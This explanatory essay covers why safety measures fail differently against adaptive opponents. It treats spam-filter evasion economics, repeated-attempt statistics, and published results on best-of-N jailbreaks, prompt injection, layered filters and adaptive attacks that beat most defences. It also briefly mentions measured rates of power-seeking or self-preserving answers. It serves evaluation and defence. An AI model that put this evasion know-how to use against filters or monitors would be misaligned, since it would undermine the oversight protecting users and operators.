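# Why safety measures fail differently with and without an adaptive opponent

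## Harm with an opponent and harm without one

Email services, social platforms and AI companies try to protect people from harm with safeguards such as filters that block messages, training that makes an AI model decline certain requests, and account checks that keep some users out. All of these safeguards make mistakes, and the damage those mistakes do depends heavily on whether somebody is looking for them. Some harms involve an adaptive opponent, meaning a person or group that benefits when a safeguard misses something and that changes tactics in response to the safeguard. Other harms have causes that do not change in response to the safeguard.

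Spammers are adaptive opponents. When a filter blocks a message, the spammer can reword it, send it again and keep whichever version gets through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to fool them, partly by adding innocent words. Once the filters caught those tricks, spammers moved on to new ones.

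A safeguard can fail a person in distress who isn't trying to get around it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written patient cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. One case described a 27-year-old who had suicidal thoughts and was seeking help. The service showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 of its replies to this description. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of 16 replies, although the patient was in just as much danger. Across several scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, only four of 14 written versions triggered the banner.

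In both failures, the safeguard missed warning signs that appeared beside harmless material, but what happens next differs. The spammer notices that a message got through and sends many more like it. The patient wasn't trying to avoid the banner by mentioning the laboratory results, and may never know that it should have appeared. Other patients with normal results will keep encountering the same fault at about the same rate until OpenAI fixes it, and no patient will then start looking for a way around the fix.

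### What safeguards do and how they err

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as spam and ordinary mail. Developers usually build one from labelled examples. The classifier gives each new case a score, and the operator blocks cases that score above a chosen threshold. AI companies place separate models, called safeguard classifiers, around a chatbot to screen what people ask and what the chatbot answers. In refusal training, the developer trains the chatbot's own model further on harmful requests until it tends to decline them. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a working draft for non-specialists, describes training and filtering as model providers' two main techniques. In training-data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before the model learns from it, so that the model has less of it to reproduce. A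 jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that a safeguard lets through or fails to respond to, such as a crisis banner not appearing when it should. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless case that a safeguard blocks or flags. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) gives examples from historical and medical discussions, where words such as "bomb" set off filters even though the filters are large models that do much more than match keywords.

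The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful before any screening, strongly affects what an error rate means in practice. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will catch 90 harmful messages, miss 10 and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. The false alarms occur whether or not the classifier faces an opponent, but an opponent can change the number of misses. If the senders know nothing about the classifier, it will miss about 10 harmful messages in the next 100,000 as well. If they can find out which messages got through, they can write their next 100 to resemble those.

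### Three situations

The harmful cases that a safeguard meets can stay the same, drift for unrelated reasons, or change because of the safeguard.

Testing a safety measure is fairly simple when there is no opponent and the inputs stay the same. A developer can measure the miss rate on a representative sample and expect roughly that rate in use. The sample may still lack some rare cases, but nothing makes them more common after launch.

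Drift is change over time that is not a response to the safeguard. For example, teenagers' slang for feeling desperate changes, or people start asking about overdoses of a new drug, and a detector built on last year's messages begins to miss more of the messages it should catch. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent messages, which works because the slang does not change in response to the retraining.

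That remedy fails when the cases change because of the safeguard. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that learning methods designed for drift let the data change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". In their own model, the opponent can alter only harmful cases, and loses something with each alteration (a spammer's message may sell less once it is reworded). The opponent chooses the alteration that gets a case past the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes it only if that loss is less than a successful evasion is worth. Which cases change, and how, therefore depends on where the classifier draws the line between harmful and innocent, and the opponent's best alteration changes when the developer moves that line.

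Let D be the mix of cases a safeguard meets, and θ the safeguard's settings. If the cases stay the same, D is constant. If they drift over time, D depends on the date, written D(t). If an opponent adapts to the safeguard, D depends on the settings, written D(θ). Retraining on recent data then produces new settings, θ₂, that suit the cases seen under the old settings, D(θ₁), but the new version will face D(θ₂). A fresh sample has the same weakness as a test set, because it records attempts against the version the developer has just replaced.

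The notation D(θ) comes from research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that alter what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which treats people's strategic adaptation to a decision rule as a special case. People who respond to a model are not always hostile, so "opponent" can be the wrong word for them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. The family means no harm, but the number of books may now be less informative about the pupil.

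Some researchers use "drift" for any change in the data, whatever its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates "performative drift", which a deployed model causes, from "intrinsic drift", which has other sources, and points out that one system can show both. A rise in misses is therefore not enough to identify the cause. One also has to ask whether the cases would have changed in the same way without the safeguard.

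### Safety and security

Writers on AI often make a similar distinction between safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with attackers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that engineers often draw the line by intent in this way. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use the same distinction to define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks.

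Other authors distinguish safety from security differently. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), named after a Chinese word that covers both ideas, defines safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings and security as keeping the surroundings from harming the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert assessment, counts both malicious misuse and malfunction under safety, and reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. If a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon, the jailbreak exposes a security failure under Lin and colleagues' definition, while the report counts the resulting harm under safety. The British government also switched terms in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned its focus to national security and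 crime.

Lin and colleagues argue for separating harm with an opponent from harm without one because the two need different tools. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. The receiver repeats the computation, and if the numbers don't match, noise has corrupted something. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a matching number for the altered version. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues conclude that research programmes, budgets and regulations should also distinguish the two kinds of threat. The separation is less clear in AI, where companies expect the same refusal training to deal with both careless and determined users.

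Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that refusal training and filters reduce accidental harm, even though critics sometimes cite successful jailbreaks as proof that these measures do not work. They say evaluators should judge the measures separately with and without an attacker. Accidents are fairly stable once identified, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide to future ones. But an attacker may be able to cause a failure every time that would happen by chance only once in a million times, which makes past frequencies a poor guide. Safety evaluators therefore look at average performance, while security evaluators look at the worst case. A company that considers only the worst case may reject a cheap measure because a determined attacker could get round it, even though the measure would prevent many accidents.

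The same problem arises in incident reporting. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a guest article about the organisation's reporting framework, compares a security camera that fails to recognise people with certain facial features with one that misses people who have altered their features to evade it. Investigators of deliberate evasion need to know how easy the alteration is and how many people know of it, and may have reason to keep the weakness secret until someone fixes it. Requiring such details in every accident report would obscure what matters about the accident. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) likewise finds security teams' threat modelling generally unsuited to measuring the hazards of AI systems.

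Even so, both Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage the two together, mainly because safety measures themselves need protection. Some malicious people will disguise their requests or persist after a refusal, so a developer who relies on refusal training to prevent malicious use must also defend the refusals against them. Rescorla adds that accidents and attacks both arise because nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input. The best current practice for AI systems that take actions is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do, which helps with or without an opponent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for such systems, also found that one requirement often protects against both mistakes and adversaries. A spending limit, for instance, stops an overlarge payment whether the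 model has made an error or a fraudster has tricked it.

Joint management also reveals conflicts. Adversarial training exposes a model to deliberately distorted inputs so that it learns to withstand them, but Qi and colleagues cite research in which it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. A team responsible only for defending against attacks would count the training as a success despite the lost accuracy.

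Both positions rest largely on argument and on analogy with fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Neither paper measures whether organisations do better when they handle the two kinds of harm separately. Qi and colleagues' best practical example concerns medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing device risks, yet in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. This is a good reason to name attackers explicitly and test for them, but a much weaker reason to give the work to separate departments.

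### Why intent is a poor dividing line

People's intent doesn't reliably predict how hard they will try to get past a safeguard. A malicious user might type a plainly harmful request into a chatbot, receive a refusal and give up. This user didn't adapt the wording to the safeguard, so a model trained to refuse plain requests handles the request as it would any case in a fixed test set. By contrast, a teenager with no malicious intent might ask a question for a school project on extremism, receive a refusal, reword the question four times and use the version that works. The teenager has carried out a small search and is applying optimisation pressure, which is the repeated selection of inputs, tactics or behaviours because they get past a safeguard or score well on a measure.

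Rescorla calls the boundary between safety and security "somewhat blurry" because models sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives ordinary users an incentive to try again, perhaps by pleading that they will lose their job. Rescorla's definition of a safety issue combines two conditions, that no party is malicious and that no party is trying to get around the controls. The pleading user is not malicious but is trying to get around the controls. Qi and colleagues place people who provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement in a similar grey area.

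In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations based on 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose. In each conversation, a well-meaning user followed up on the model's first answer. When the user explained the innocent purpose, all 14 models became more useful, but their average harmfulness score also rose, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale. When the user only objected, rephrased or made small talk, the score rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Part of the increase arises because each conversation is scored by its worst reply, which gives longer conversations more chances to score badly, but a user who retries also has more chances of getting a harmful reply.

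People in crisis can also weaken a safeguard without meaning any harm. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in 99.7% of first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The scripted user then declined up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, while the most persistent kept recommending it through nearly all ten refusals. How often a chatbot should repeat the recommendation is an open question, as Nepal and colleagues say, but a test that ended with the first reply would not have shown this difference.

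The pressure on a safeguard depends on how many attempts people make, what they learn from each one, and whether they keep and share what works. The teenager stops after getting an answer, but a fraud ring has reason to continue as long as the method makes money. Intent matters here mainly because it predicts persistence, though a company deciding whether to close an account will also care about intent itself.

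For the same reason, it is more useful to classify kinds of harm than individual users. A harm category is adversarial if adaptive opponents cause a large share of the damage, and non-adversarial if the causes do not change in response to the safeguard. Few real categories are purely one or the other, so classifying them requires evidence about where most of the damage comes from. A few people may reword their messages to avoid a crisis banner, but if most of the harm comes from messages like the one with the laboratory results, looking for evaders will not reveal the main fault.

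## What a search for errors does to a low error rate

Suppose a filter misses 1% of the harmful cases that reach it. If a million harmful cases come from people who know nothing about the filter, about 10,000 will get through, and halving the miss rate will halve that number.

Now suppose that one person wants to get a single harmful message through and can keep trying. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and assume for now that the tries are independent, so that p stays the same however many have failed. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

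1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a miss rate p of 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 tries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459. The first success takes an average of 1/p tries, or 100. If the developer halves the miss rate, the average rises to 200, which adds six minutes for someone whose software sends 1,000 messages an hour.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to explain why published success rates for jailbreaks are hard to compare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), a tester who allows 90 attempts at each request will report a success rate of about 60%, while a tester who allows one attempt will report 1%.

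### Reusing and sharing a success

A spammer gets most of the benefit after the first success. If the filter gives identical messages identical scores, the spammer can send the version that got through to a million people. The filter will then miss nearly everything this spammer sends, while a test on last month's messages still shows a miss rate of 1%. Sharing also reduces the number of tries needed. A thousand spammers working separately would need about 100,000 in total, but only about 100 if the first to succeed shares the message with the rest.

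A success against a chatbot is less dependable, because a chatbot's answers are partly random and it may refuse a request it answered a minute earlier. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that resending prompts that had worked once produced a harmful answer about 20% of the time. That is still a large advantage, since each further success takes five tries on average, compared with 100 at a rate of 1%.

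Successful attacks also tend to work less often on other systems. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved the messages from 62 successful attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which one AI model attacks another, and replayed them. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the model originally beaten and in 12% against other models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only six of 114.

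### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of getting through, but some usually get through much more easily than others. A model that has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request each time someone asks will fail on 1% of single attempts. So will a model that always answers one harmful request in 100 and never answers the other 99. After 100 attempts at every request, the first model will have answered about 63% of the requests, while the second will still have answered 1%.

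Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of success rates across requests with a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Under this model, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for instance, the average success rate on a single attempt is 1%, and the share of requests answered at least once is about 22% after 100 attempts and 37% after 1,000. If every request had the same 1% chance, those shares would be 63% and more than 99.9%.

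Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack with the higher success rate after one attempt may not have the higher rate after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another after one attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

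In the best-known early measurements, Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, without using earlier failures to improve later attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% within 100 attempts, and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally difficult, the rate would have risen from 41% after 100 attempts to nearly 100% long before the 10,000th. A run of 100 attempts with GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

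Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with a power law, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), where a and b vary between models. Using the first 1,000 text attempts, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) later found that success does not follow a clean power law, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating much further.

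More recent figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic published results for repeated attempts in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives further figures, and VentureBeat reported some for the model's successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic also compared its own models with competitors' in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The table compares these measurements with the formula's predictions based on the success rate of a single attempt. The tests differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

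| Model and test | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, attacks by expert testers | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, operating a computer, standard thinking | Anthropic, Opus 4.5 card | 0.71% | 28.6% after 200 | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, varied tasks | Anthropic, Opus 5 card | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
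| Opus 5, varied tasks | Anthropic, Opus 5 card | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repetition raises the success rate in every row, but by less than the formula predicts. Another test in the Opus 5 card suggests why. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer with extended thinking on. Only 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. About one in 13 attempts succeeded in that scenario, so the average describes none of the scenarios well. If the same number of successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

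If attacks succeed first on the easiest requests, each later attempt should add fewer new successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found this pattern in attacks that revise a prompt step by step. In one kind of attack on Claude Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes came at the first step, and the number of new successes had fallen sharply by the third.

Attempts can lack independence in other ways. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, because p rises as the search goes on. An attacker who keeps repeating the same message will do worse if the filter always gives it the same score, because if the first copy fails, the rest will too. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers check whether repeated attempts produce different responses before they draw conclusions from the number of attempts.

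The measured success rate also depends on how answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each with identical wording. A crude check that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 100%. An AI judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as an attacker's successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless answers. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every apparent success by hand.

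### Two layers of protection

Operators often put one safeguard behind another. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful cases and that their misses are independent. Together they will miss one case in 10,000. Out of a million harmful cases, about 100 will get past both filters, compared with 10,000 if there were only one.

This calculation is too favourable if both filters have the same weaknesses, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples. If the second filter misses half of the cases that got past the first, one harmful case in 200 will get past both. A second filter also adds false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless cases may together block almost 2%.

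An opponent who must get past both filters at once, and who learns nothing from a failure, needs 10,000 tries on average. An opponent who can see which filter blocked each attempt, and can deal with the filters separately, needs about 200. Finding something that gets past the first filter takes about 100 tries. The opponent then keeps that part of the message and changes the rest until it gets past the second filter, which takes about 100 more. A third filter would raise this opponent's total to about 300 tries and the first opponent's to a million.

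The shortcut works only if the opponent can tell the filters apart and can change one part of the message without spoiling the other. An operator can make it harder by giving the same reply whichever filter blocked the message, and by choosing layers that examine different things. The browser tests in the Opus 5 card offer some support for using different kinds of layers. One layer looked for hidden instructions in incoming material, and the other could block dangerous outgoing actions. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without the layers, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With both layers, the testers succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and in none against Opus 5. But ten attempts is a short search, and the results don't show how the layers would hold up after several hundred.

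Results from longer searches are less encouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past every filter they tried, even when they combined several. The Opus 4.5 card also includes results for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, operating a computer with extended thinking. Additional safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt by about a third, from 14.2% to 9.1%. But they gave no visible protection over 200 attempts, after which the attacker had succeeded in 92.9% of cases with the safeguards and 85.7% without them.

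### Testing for harm without an opponent

When there is no opponent, a developer needs a test sample that resembles the cases the safeguard will handle in use, including their harmless details. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that normal laboratory results made a crisis banner disappear, a fault that a test of only bare statements of suicidal intent would not have revealed.

The size of the sample limits what a clean result can show. Suppose a chatbot makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but a rate just under that would still mean almost a million errors in a billion conversations. In general, n cases without an error rule out rates above about 3/n at this confidence level.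 To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million conversations without an error and a reliable way to judge all of them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate failures too rare for an ordinary test to catch. An ordinary test records whether the model's answer to each query was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, which might be 1 in 10,000 even if every answer the testers saw was safe. As the number of queries grows, the highest of these probabilities tends to rise, and the researchers found that it rises fairly regularly. When they converted each probability p into −log(−log p), the highest values lay close to a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line to the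 ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to a larger number of queries.

In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 queries would be. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of these forecasts. That is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of the same size might have recorded no failures. Across their forecasts of the riskiest query in this area, the method's estimate was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how often models set up as assistants for ordinary fields such as sales and medicine would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These experiments involved no attacker, and the worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

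The repeated-attempt formula can be generalized to queries with different failure probabilities. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Millions of users can therefore expose a rare fault without any of them looking for it.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Their forecasts extend at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Even their forecasts of misuse cover only people who do not adapt. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and the line fitted to the old queries may not hold for the new ones.

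### Testing for harm with an opponent

A static test uses a fixed set of cases gathered before the safeguard was built, or without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attackers see how the safeguard responds and revise their attempts. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared the two on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them.

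The gap was similar for defences that work in quite different ways. Two rely on instructions that help the model keep to its user's task. Static attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate filters tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the most resistant let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

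They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences. In a selected set of tests, the researchers' automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. An automated adaptive test can therefore show that a defence is weak, but a good result does not show that it is strong. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Their automated adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

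How much an attack adapts can matter even when the attacker makes many attempts. Two teams tested circuit breakers, a training method intended to make a model resist jailbreaks, on requests from the same collection. Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per request without learning from failures, and succeeded on 52% of the requests. Nasr and colleagues' attack used feedback to improve, and succeeded on every request it tested. The teams used different budgets, so learning may not explain the whole difference.

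Jain and colleagues measured adaptation more directly. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as one in which a hidden message tries to make the defender reveal a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's replies from earlier rounds, but the defender had no memory of them. In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 1.0% of contests against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The rates were still rising when the contests stopped.

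This rise alone does not prove that the attackers learned anything. Each model defended in 315 contests, and by the 3/n rule, no successes in 315 first rounds is compatible with a success rate of almost 1%. Fifteen independent rounds at that rate would produce at least one success in about 13% of contests. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in three scenarios and gave only some attackers a record of their earlier attempts. Attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none of 36, although both groups had 15 attempts per contest. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

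Defenders can also benefit from memory. In another experiment, an Opus attacker succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and in 31% when the defender could see earlier rounds. An operator cannot rely on that benefit if attackers can open a new conversation or account.

### Are laboratory attackers too strong?

Companies can reasonably object that tests like these exaggerate the danger. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much work it would take. When they attacked filters, their software also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which many real services would not reveal. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each.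 A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target system is set up, and repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught.

The objection is right that the attacker's effort matters. A success rate after unlimited effort is a poor guide to how many attacks an operator should expect next month, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But several of the results did not depend on special advantages. The human competitors had only limited information and feedback. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time against one defence without knowing how it worked, and full knowledge raised the rate only to 95%. Hughes and colleagues needed no inside access, and almost anyone could afford their $9 run. In the red-team study of Claude models, the most effective attack on the newest model, Fable 5.1, was also the cheapest, since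 it involved no repeated revision.

Laboratory attackers can also be weaker than real ones. The AI attackers in Jain and colleagues' benchmark were limited to 15 rounds and sometimes refused to attack because their developers had trained them to avoid harmful behaviour. In the coding tests for Opus 5, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5. A low success rate in such a test may reflect the attacker's limits as much as the strength of the defence.

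In one public challenge, 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. The result suggested that training had made such attacks much harder, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, thought it gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the 6,000 attempts had been a random sample of everything future attackers would try, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05%. But attackers are not drawn at random, and one who succeeds can tell the others what worked.

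The number of attempts a real opponent can make depends partly on how quickly the operator reacts. Suppose again that each try has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, and that each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. An opponent who never loses the account will almost certainly succeed eventually, and one who can replace lost accounts will need only about six on average. An opponent who can practise on a copy of the filter may not need to risk an account until they have found a way past it.

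## Spam filters and the economics of evasion

A spammer has no reason to keep looking for ways past a filter once the search costs more than it earns. Dalvi and colleagues included this calculation in their 2004 experiments, in which a program acts as the spammer and disguises each message at the lowest possible cost. Researchers later measured what real spammers earned and spent, and found that the spammers' banking arrangements were harder to replace than anything else they relied on.

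### The spammer's calculation

The filter in the 2004 experiments uses naive Bayes, then the standard method for sorting spam. It gives each word a weight according to how much more common the word is in spam than in innocent mail. For a message with features x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each recording whether a particular word is present, the score is

log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | innocent)].

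This is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The filter blocks the message if the odds exceed a threshold, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the version described here, the filter gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for each spam message it misses and loses ten for each legitimate message it blocks. With these values, blocking is the better choice only if the odds are above 5.5 to 1.

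The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one point for each innocent word added to disguise it. Disguising a message is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 20 added words bring its score below the filter's threshold. Suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold. If each added word lowers the score by 0.5, about 12 words are enough, so the spammer loses 12 points to gain 20. If each word lowers it by only 0.25, the spammer would lose about 24 points to gain 20, and so leaves the message as it is.

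Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They also tested a spammer who could only replace words with synonyms, with each replacement counting as one point, and a second filter adjusted for the spammer's behaviour.

| Filter | What the spammer could do | Spam missed, out of 481 | Innocent messages blocked |
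|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Add words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Add words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Replace words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed about a fifth of the spam when the spammer made no changes, and all of it once the spammer could add words.

The adjusted filter works backwards from the message it receives to the messages the spammer might have started with. If A(x) is the spammer's best alteration of a message x, the probability that a piece of spam arrives in the form x′ is

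P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

Under this rule, a message with just enough innocent words to pass the ordinary filter becomes more suspicious, because much spam would end up looking like it. A message that the ordinary filter would block, but that a few extra words could have disguised, becomes less suspicious, because a spammer would probably have added those words. The adjusted filter could therefore catch more spam and also block less innocent mail.

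In the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues tested drift by training both filters on Ling-Spam and then using them on a different collection of 1,431 emails, whose innocent messages were about conferences and jobs. They report results "only marginally worse" than those of filters trained on the second collection, but give no figures. In these experiments, an unrelated change in the mail did little damage, while a change aimed at the filter made it useless. The comparison is rough because real spammers wrote the spam in both collections, so the second may reflect some adaptation too, and because a different unrelated change might have done more harm.

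The adjusted filter's recovery also depended on favourable assumptions. Dalvi and colleagues gave it the spammer's exact costs and gains, which no email provider has. Their spammer knew every weight in the ordinary filter but did not expect anyone to adjust it. When the researchers let both sides keep responding, performance kept alternating between two levels. The words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them until the filter treated them as innocent again. The adjusted filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round, but an operator could not install one version and leave it alone.

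### Learning a filter from the outside

Real spammers do not know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much spammers could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones arrived. The attacker in their study starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then tries to get the blocked message through with as few changes as possible.

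If a(x) measures how much the attacker loses by sending message x instead of the ideal one, the attacker's best result is the minimum of a(x) over all messages the filter lets through. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always find a message within a factor of two of this minimum when the filter adds up word weights and every changed word adds the same amount to a(x). The number of test messages required grows only polynomially with the number of words, so a large vocabulary doesn't make the search infeasible. Lowd and Meek also proved that determining whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is computationally intractable in general. The attacker doesn't need to know this, because finding a message with a low a(x) requires only partial knowledge of the filter.

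Lowd and Meek then trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, and ran 1,000 simulated attacks for each combination of filter and word list. In 16% of the attacks on one filter and 28% on the other, the attacker never found a starting point. For the remaining attacks, the median number of test messages ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. More than half of these attacks found a disguise that required at most 17% more change than the minimum, and the worst required 50% more.

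These numbers are much larger than the 100 tries an attacker needs on average to get one message past a filter that misses 1% of spam, but the longer search produces a message close to the best possible one, along with knowledge that may help disguise the next. At 1,000 test messages an hour, the median search would take between nine hours and 11 days. Lowd and Meek did not test a frequently retrained filter, and left open whether knowledge gained today would be useful tomorrow. If retraining makes that knowledge useless, daily retraining would interrupt the 11-day search but not the nine-hour one.

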